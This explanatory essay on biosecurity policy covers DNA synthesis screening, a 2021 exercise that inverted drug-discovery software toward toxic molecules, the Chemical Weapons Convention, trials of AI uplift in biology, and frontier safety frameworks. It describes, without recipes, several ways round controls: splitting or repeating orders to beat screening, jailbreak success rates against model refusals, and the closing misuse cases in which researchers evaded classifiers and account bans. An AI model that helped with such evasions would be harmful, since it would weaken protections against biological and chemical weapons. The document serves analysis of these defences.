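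The largest change is that the government will test whether screening works. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will decide what counts as a sequence of concern, test the screening software, and check whether suppliers can be tricked, much as Esvelt did. Screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so reporting will no longer depend entirely on companies that profit from the sale.

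The policy is also stricter on benchtop machines than the 2024 framework was. A laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to order from a supplier, so it could otherwise avoid screening altogether. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised. The policy allows some use without an internet connection, under conditions that NIST must verify. IFP has argued that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on machines that are never connected.

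Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, the same maximum as in the July policy on dangerous research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The duties phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

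Esvelt welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. But in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, he criticises some of its wording as vague and objects to the 50-nucleotide threshold, because somebody could collect shorter, unscreened pieces from several suppliers. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that laboratory techniques have advanced so much in the past six months that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They are working on screening for shorter pieces and on updates to deal with AI agents. However, a lower threshold would bring many routine orders under the rules, since laboratories use very short pieces of DNA all the time.

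Gigi Gronvall, the immunologist who also criticised the July policy, has broader objections. The rules apply only in the United States. They cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers are only encouraged to buy back or exchange. She also points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it, so somebody could make a dangerous pathogen that way. Gronvall considers screening necessary, but wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics too.

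IFP's claim that almost every route requires synthetic DNA is hard to fully reconcile with Gronvall's view. They differ partly because IFP is concerned with engineered viruses that could cause a pandemic, while Gronvall considers a wider range of pathogens. But IFP sees screening mainly as a way to gain time until better defences are available, so the two don't disagree much about where the money should eventually go.

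NIST also has a lot to do in less than a year, and its duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, shares this worry, though he calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt expects biosafety officers to have a heavy workload. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) had already warned that rules of this kind may overburden institutions with few staff and produce oversight that is less thorough in practice than on paper.

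### What partial coverage is worth

The most important limit of the policy is that it covers only buyers with federal money. A company with private investors, or a person with a credit card, can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. How much this matters depends on how buyers choose their suppliers. If they choose at random,

share of bad orders stopped = share of suppliers that screen × share of bad orders those suppliers catch

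If 80% of suppliers screen orders and catch 90% of the bad ones, they stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of bad orders, assuming these are spread evenly across suppliers. Buyers who know which suppliers don't screen will order from those, and none of their orders will be stopped, however good the other suppliers' software is.

Even a buyer who chooses suppliers at random can try again after a refusal. If he places five orders, each with a 28% chance of success, and suppliers don't report refusals, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.72^5, or about 81%. If every supplier screened, each order would have a 10% chance of success, and the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Reporting could stop him after the first refusal, by leading the police to him or at least warning every other supplier.

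| Chance that at least one bad order gets through | One order | Five orders, no shared reports | Up to five orders, first refusal ends the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of suppliers screen, buyer chooses at random | 28% | 81% | 28% |
| 80% of suppliers screen, buyer knows who doesn't | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All suppliers screen | 10% | 41% | 10% |

In the last column, the buyer stops once an order succeeds. The figures apply only if one successful order is enough and suppliers make their mistakes independently. A buyer who needed five separate orders to all succeed would find it much harder. If the suppliers all use the same software, an order that one of them refuses will probably fail everywhere, so repeated attempts gain less, but an order that gets past one supplier's screening will also get past the others'.

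Sentinel Bio's staff are more optimistic about partial coverage. They aim to have 80% of suppliers screening orders by 2030, with 90% of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In their model, going from 10% to 20% coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefits rise quickly only above 50 or 60%. The model relies heavily on deterrence. An attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation each time he orders, and may decide not to try. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had a LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one.

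The comparison suits a cautious criminal. It is weaker for a person who needs to succeed only once and doesn't expect to survive, although even that person would want to avoid arrest before the attack. It also holds only while buyers are unsure which suppliers screen, and IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. The November policy requires such a list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health department will maintain it for the public, since scientists who must buy from certified suppliers need to know who they are.

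A supplier missing from the list may still screen orders, so some uncertainty will remain. But the list narrows the search for a supplier that doesn't, which moves the situation towards the middle row of the table. A law that bound all suppliers would remove the conflict, because a company's absence from the list would then suggest that it was breaking the law or not selling to Americans.

### Extending the rules to every supplier

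Two bipartisan bills in Congress would close most of the gaps in screening. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), in January. It would cover everyone who sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines to make it, wherever the seller is based and whoever pays. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would review them at least every two years. Suppliers would face audits and surprise tests at random intervals, and a court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, or an individual up to $500,000.

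S. 3741 also provides for a shared system to detect orders that a customer has split among several suppliers, which no single supplier could notice. Suppliers would submit the information in a form that protects customers' privacy, which matters to drug companies that don't want competitors to learn what they are working on. To limit the burden, the rules could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and offer faster review to universities with a good record.

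The House bill is H.R. 10197. Neither it nor the Senate bill had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November 2026, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It would also cover sales by American suppliers to foreign customers, which the Senate bill as introduced does not. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists three other bills on the subject.

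The idea faces little organised opposition. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation helped organise. Esvelt, Endy and executives of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed it. The signatories call the evidence on present dangers from AI "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI.

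The manufacturers also have a commercial interest in a law, because they already pay for screening and their competitors would have to do the same. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, among the risks. Because of this risk, it is important to watch who writes the technical standards. But the risk is a weak reason to let the other companies keep selling unscreened DNA, particularly as free screening software is available to small suppliers.

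Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain named mandatory screening a priority in 2025, the EU included it in its Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory package, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. In June 2026, IFP wrote that governments had still not put mandates into practice. It cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 of cost. The figure depends on the assumed probability of an attack, which nobody knows, but the costs are low enough that an attack needn't be likely for screening to be worthwhile.

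If every supplier in the United States, China and the EU screened orders, that would cover about 69% of the companies in IFP's count, short of the 80% target. Hopkins notes that suppliers around the world may follow American screening rules to keep their American customers, rather than because of diplomacy among many governments. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to a German supplier that adopted better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Suppliers without such customers lack this incentive.

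The November policy requires suppliers to report suspicious orders and keep records, but it applies only to suppliers that want federally funded customers. The Senate bill as introduced covers every supplier to the American market, but doesn't expressly require them to report suspicious customers to the police or to keep records for any fixed time. In the table, a persistent buyer still has a 41% chance of succeeding under universal screening alone, and reports that reliably ended his attempts would reduce that to 10%. Congress should therefore add the policy's reporting and record-keeping duties to the bill before passing it.

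## Drug-discovery software that can design poisons

Drug companies use software to try to predict dangers that nobody has identified yet, whereas the software that screens DNA orders looks for known ones. Many promising drugs turn out to be poisonous, and a company that finds out late has wasted years of work. Chemists therefore train models on past measurements to estimate how toxic a molecule will be before anybody makes it. They combine these with *generative models*, which propose new molecules, and use the toxicity estimates to steer the proposals towards safe ones. In 2021 a small American company tried steering them towards toxic molecules instead.

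### Six hours and 40,000 molecules

Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that a conference asked the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals for a talk on how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The conference, Spiez CONVERGENCE, meets in Switzerland every two years to discuss research that might threaten national security. The company's staff had designed drugs by computer for many years but, by their own account, had hardly thought about misuse. To answer the question, they set their software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it listed about 40,000. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

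Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They wrote the paper with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team also briefed the White House science office.

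An app that warns people with allergies which dishes contain peanuts can also find the dish with the most peanuts. Drug-discovery software can be misused in the same way. It scores each molecule and takes points off for predicted harm. If predicted harm earns points instead, the same software searches for poisons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of research on cancer drugs, describes the switch as little more than a change of sign.

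Drug-discovery software needs what it has learned about toxicity to protect patients, so developers can't solve the problem by removing that knowledge. The better the software gets at predicting side effects, the better it would also be at finding poisons, because both tasks use the same ability. By contrast, the developer of a general AI assistant can train it to refuse questions about weapons, and most users will never notice.

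The authors published their general result but left out the operational details, which is roughly what the American biosecurity board first wanted for the bird flu papers. Withholding details was easier here because no health official needed to know the molecules. The article may still have given somebody the idea. Anyone able to run such software could probably have thought of it, although the company's own staff hadn't until conference organizers asked them.

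### How far a list is from a weapon

Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as the software predicted. Some accounts missed this, including *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a podcast interview by saying that the model could design thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as a known nerve agent. The cancer-drug review is more careful, concluding that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such software, but not that the resulting molecules were toxic.

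A long list of predicted poisons may consist mostly of false alarms. Suppose the software screens 10 million molecules, of which 1,000 are extremely toxic. If it correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others, its list will contain 900 real poisons and about 40,000 false alarms, and only tests could show which are which. These figures are invented, but drug companies know the problem well, because their computer-designed candidates often fail in the laboratory.

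The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the predictions were sensible. They are weaker evidence about the new molecules, because such models usually do worse on molecules unlike those they were trained on.

Even a correct prediction might not help an attacker much. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and adds that the world already has enough such weapons. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports this point. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and a nerve agent that governments had known about for decades, and its difficulties began after it had chosen that molecule. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the cult had hoped to kill far more.

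An attacker still has to obtain ingredients, make the substance and deliver it, and each step has its own controls, which apply regardless of who has the software. Governments restrict trade in many of the ingredients, and suppliers can refuse a suspicious customer. Making the substance is a crime in itself, and so is possessing a device designed to release it, even if the device and the substance are kept in different places.

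The strongest reply to von Csefalvay is that AI may also make the later steps easier. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the international treaty against such weapons, asked a group of experts to study the subject. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's report, warns that people could misuse AI to reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The experts are particularly interested in automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments that a scientist may direct remotely. These laboratories depend less on the practical skill that chemists acquire over years. They are still mostly found in advanced research, but companies are starting to sell the equipment.

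This is a good reason to watch automated laboratories, though they may also provide a new place to stop misuse. A company that runs experiments for remote customers can check who they are and what they order, much as a DNA supplier can. A chemist working alone doesn't face this check.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its drafters faced the problem of dual use from the start. Banning every poisonous chemical would have closed many factories, because industry needs large amounts of many of them. But a ban limited to known weapons would not have covered weapons invented later.

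They solved it with a rule called the *general purpose criterion*. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but anyone who releases that chlorine to hurt people is using a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists.

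The rule also covers molecules that nobody has invented yet, which was one of its aims, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* A poison from the 2021 exercise would be illegal as soon as somebody made it for use as a weapon, even if it wasn't on the treaty's lists. For example, the people who attacked a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 used a type of nerve agent that was not listed. The treaty already banned it as a weapon, but members didn't add agents of that type to the lists until the end of 2019.

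The treaty lists chemicals in three *schedules*, which mainly determine where inspectors look. Members must declare what they do with listed chemicals above certain amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites to check the declarations. The schedules also govern trade. According to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, members may trade chemicals from Schedules 1 and 2 only with each other. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, to a non-member if the buyer certifies the use and promises not to pass them on.

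American rules on dangerous pathogens moved from a list of agents to a judgement about consequences. The Convention uses both, which is better because inspectors with a list know what to check, and courts can still convict someone whose poison isn't on it. The Convention also requires members to make the conduct it bans a crime for individuals and companies under national law, so it covers a lone chemist as well as an army.

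However, purpose is difficult to inspect. Routine visits are cooperative, and inspectors compare a site with its declaration instead of investigating it. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in that country at short notice, and the other may not refuse. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

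Syria shows what can happen when a government ignores the ban. It joined the Convention in 2013. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had attacked the town of Douma with chlorine in 2018. Such an attack was undoubtedly illegal. OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025) notes that by 2023 the world had destroyed all *declared* stocks of chemical weapons. That is a great achievement, but it doesn't cover any stocks that governments kept secret.

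Software makes purpose even harder to judge. The treaty's definition covers chemicals, munitions and equipment, and a list of molecules on a computer is none of these. Somebody who drew up the list to make weapons might be guilty of developing them, but the file would look the same as one a company made for a conference talk. The OPCW's inspectors visit chemical plants and do not examine drug companies' computers.

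### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

The Convention binds governments, and through their laws everybody else. Its voluntary counterpart is the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a short code for people who work with chemicals. Germany proposed the idea in 2014, and the OPCW held two workshops in 2015. OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015) records that 33 participants from all regions of the world agreed on the text. They worked from an analysis of 142 existing codes and found that these had much in common. They also thought that people follow a code more readily if they wrote it themselves, so they offered the guidelines as material for other organisations' codes.

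Most of the text is general. Chemistry should benefit humankind and the environment, and teachers, policymakers and people who work in chemistry should be aware that chemicals can be used as weapons. A few points are more specific. People who work in chemistry should protect chemicals and equipment from theft and report misuse to the authorities, and supervisors are responsible for ensuring that their staff don't use the laboratory for harm.

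The guidelines carry no penalties and nobody checks compliance, so their effect depends on who adopts them. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry endorsed them, and Diplomat Magazine reports that 30 scientists from 18 countries used them to write a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. The endorsement in OPCW's *International Chemical Trade Association Endorses Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2022) may be the most useful, because that association represents more than 1,300 distributors, who decide every day whether to sell chemicals to strangers.

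The guidelines are less helpful for drug-discovery software. Under them, chemists should prevent the misuse of "scientific knowledge, tools and technologies", which includes software, and also promote the exchange of information for peaceful purposes. The guidelines don't explain what to do when these duties conflict, as they did for Urbina and colleagues. A programmer who never touches a chemical may not even realise that the guidelines apply to him. They had existed for six years when the conference invitation prompted the staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to consider the danger for the first time. Such invitations are a very inexpensive safeguard, and *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a paper on the conference series, reports that they often have this effect on speakers.

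### Proposals for software and laboratories

Urbina and his co-authors mainly wanted their own profession to pay attention. Hendrix, in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, reports that they proposed more ethics training for science and computing students, and an industry code of conduct under which companies would train employees and secure their technology. They also suggested a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Researchers who publish a model could let others use it through a service they control instead of giving everybody a copy.

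Controlled access is the most practical of these ideas, because the owner can see who is using the model and withdraw permission, but it can't restrict software that is already public. Training is worthwhile for people who haven't thought about misuse, as the authors themselves hadn't, but it won't stop someone who intends to poison people.

Companies that make molecules to order could do more to prevent misuse. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" says these companies face few checks on making new toxic substances, and comparing orders with a list of known weapons will not catch a new molecule. DNA suppliers have a similar problem with AI-designed proteins. But a manufacturer could use software to predict the toxicity of each molecule ordered and question the customer if the result is alarming. Many customers would have a legitimate reason for the order, since cancer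 drugs are often poisonous by design, so a person would have to review the results.

The OPCW began examining AI before it created its expert group. AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, lists an April 2024 meeting with companies including IBM and Google DeepMind, and a global conference in Morocco that October. The OPCW also runs a research competition, funded by the EU and Britain, to find uses of AI that would help it carry out the treaty.

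The expert group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. In March 2026 it published 16 recommendations, half of which concern the OPCW's own inspections, staff and software. For example, AI could turn decades of member states' declarations into a searchable database and look for inconsistencies, while human experts check the results. This would probably be valuable because it could help inspectors find discrepancies to follow up.

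The experts' recommendations on misuse are more modest. The OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, especially tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and warn these companies of the risks. It should also draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as someone acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. The experts did not propose licensing the software or inspecting its developers. The OPCW would need its members' agreement to do either, and it would be hard to write a rule that covered the dangerous programs without burdening every drug company.

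The experts also want the OPCW to consider using AI to explore molecules similar to known chemical weapons, and to predict how toxic they are and how inspectors might detect them. This would help laboratories prepare, because they can look for a new agent more easily if they know what traces to expect. But the OPCW would then have a list similar to the one from 2021, possibly with better predictions, and would have to guard it. The experts already advise running the organisation's future AI assistant on computers with no outside connection, and the list would need at least as much protection.

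## AI models that help with biology

The chemists who searched for poisons in 2021 had designed drugs for years, and their software would have been of little use to most other people. But anyone can discuss biology with chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These chatbots run on *large language models*, which developers train on enormous amounts of text. Scientists use the chatbots to read papers, analyse data and plan experiments. A chatbot might also help someone make a biological weapon they couldn't have made alone. Researchers call such help *uplift*, meaning the increase in what a person can do with a tool compared with what they can do without it.

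The models' test scores don't show how much more people can do with the models than without them. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. But people can learn from textbooks and videos without AI, and those who use it still have to do the experiment themselves. The best way to measure the difference is to give one group the models and another group only the internet, then compare how many people in each succeed.

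### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

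Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to choose.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

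The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, they therefore pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so a fivefold uplift is very unlikely, at least for novices using 2025 models.

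AI did seem to help people get started. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive, against 55.3% in the other group. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each of them except one. Somebody with a year instead of eight weeks might turn this progress into success. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find the materials and set one up.

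In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein fragment. Those with an AI model did slightly better, but the pilot was so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

### Why AI helped more at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for computer-based work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had answered four of the eight sets of questions, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those four.

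The large multiple started from a small base. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. (Those figures give a ratio closer to 3.4, presumably because they average the tasks differently.) The experts also had at most 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so many participants were not getting the best results from them.

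Both studies took place in 2025 with models of about the same generation, so better AI doesn't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is hands-on skill. An experienced biologist can see whether cells are healthy and handle them without contaminating them, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But bad advice also contributed to the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from Hong's trial. Before they could assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often because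 a model had told them to. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, which suggested a 21% success rate for the manual part. However, only 29 had the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the rate was up to 41%.

The 41% may be inflated, since people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with. Still, developers can correct bad advice more easily than users can acquire laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift. But *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of the newer models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

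In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that hands-on skill was ever a reliable barrier. They describe a Norwegian extremist who managed the complicated chemistry for a bomb. His success doesn't show that most people could do the same, although determined people like him are the main concern. However, Aum Shinrikyo's trained chemists had far more money and still struggled, and growing a virus takes different skills from mixing an explosive.

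The most important gap in the evidence is how much models help trained biologists, who can already handle cells and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans had flaws. The difference is large, but the exercises involved no laboratory work. METR wants researchers to start designing laboratory trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is new research.

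### What forecasters had expected

Most people who follow the subject had expected AI to help novices much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of Hong's trial came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty of them were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
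|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they began. (There were only 17 of them, so this may be partly luck.)

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the results. They thought the risk would be 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. So in their view a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk, which makes sense if much of that risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who don't need the help. They expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed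 if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, which looks rather low after the reanalysis.

### How a frontier safety framework works

New models appear faster than anyone can run such trials. METR counted four releases of leading models during the eight weeks of Hong's trial. Developers therefore need a rule for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, even though the evidence is incomplete. Their frontier safety frameworks provide one, and most work in four steps.

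A developer first describes a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards. *CB Threat Models* quotes the threshold for known weapons set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI's similar "High" threshold for biology covers meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Both companies have a further threshold for help with new kinds of weapon.

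The second step is to test each new model against the thresholds, with question sets and with exercises for novices and experts. If the model reaches a threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the framework requires particular safeguards. The safeguards Anthropic lists include filters that act during a conversation, later review of conversations, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

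The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the stricter safeguards were in place and a further test had confirmed that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stricter biology safeguards in 2025, Anthropic in May with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent. They acted because their tests could no longer rule out that the models could help a novice make a weapon, though neither company had shown that its model could. Participants in Hong's trial used Claude Opus 4 and gained little, so the precaution may have come early. METR thinks companies should act early, since good filters take months to build and a company that waits for proof of danger will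 have to rush. By 2026 Anthropic believed that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, although the company called the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

The obvious weakness of company safety policies is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and profits from the release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a substantial rewrite that it said would make its decisions more transparent. Four more versions followed within five months, one of which, according to Anthropic, revised the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still describes the policy as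 voluntary. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, is also voluntary.

Frequent revision is reasonable while the models change this fast, but it makes a promise to pause worth much less. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on the frameworks, which gives outsiders a little more to hold the companies to. (The frameworks also contain rules about misaligned systems.)

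### Five safeguards

Thresholds are useful only if the safeguards behind them work. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists five: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Companies combine them, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

**Filtering the training data** means removing dangerous documents before the model learns from them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use such methods for censorship, explains that a model can't produce information missing from its training unless somebody supplies it later. A user who already has the right papers can supply it, so filtering is most useful against people who don't know where to look. The papers that would help an attacker often help vaccine researchers too, so filtering can make the model less useful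 to them. The filtering remains effective even when people download the model and run it on their own computers.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also mentions *unlearning*, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Developers would then not have to retrain the whole model. However, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites research showing that many of these methods hide the knowledge without removing it.

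**Further training** teaches a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Users lose nothing when it works, but persistent people can often get round it. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. At that rate, the safeguards would stop most casual users but give poor protection against someone with time to keep trying.

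Some specialised models work with DNA or protein sequences instead of sentences, and they cannot refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot detect what the user intends, so any protection has to come from outside them.

**Monitoring** uses separate programs called *classifiers*, which scan requests and answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends responses proportionate to the concern. Developers can update a classifier when they discover a new way to evade it, without changing the model, and people can review flagged accounts over weeks instead of judging one message. But a classifier processes only text, so it can't determine why someone is asking how a virus avoids the immune system.

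**Access control** limits who may use a model and which of its abilities they can use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* considers it the most important of the protections, because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Even when the developer keeps the weights, the effectiveness of access control depends on how well the developer knows who its customers are.

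**Evaluation before release** helps the developer judge how strong the other four measures need to be, though it blocks nothing by itself. A low score on biology questions used to be good evidence that a model was safe, but evaluation has become harder now that models outscore experts on most of the question sets. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, while Hong's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. A company that learns of a problem this way can tighten its safeguards, but not on a model that people have already downloaded.

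### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Trials can show what people could do with AI, but not whether anyone is trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some evidence of that, describing five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All the scientists had got around the company's restrictions on where people may use its models.

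In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread better and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the request, but the people behind them returned within days.

In the second case, a scientist spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the same subject as Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work in 2011. The scientist used only some of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the better ones blocked such questions. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had mainly done clerical work.

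The other three cases are more troubling for anyone who relies on filters, because the filters mostly let them through. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but a reader who knows which genes to remove to weaken it also knows which ones to keep. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely as possible medicines. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not for cases like these.

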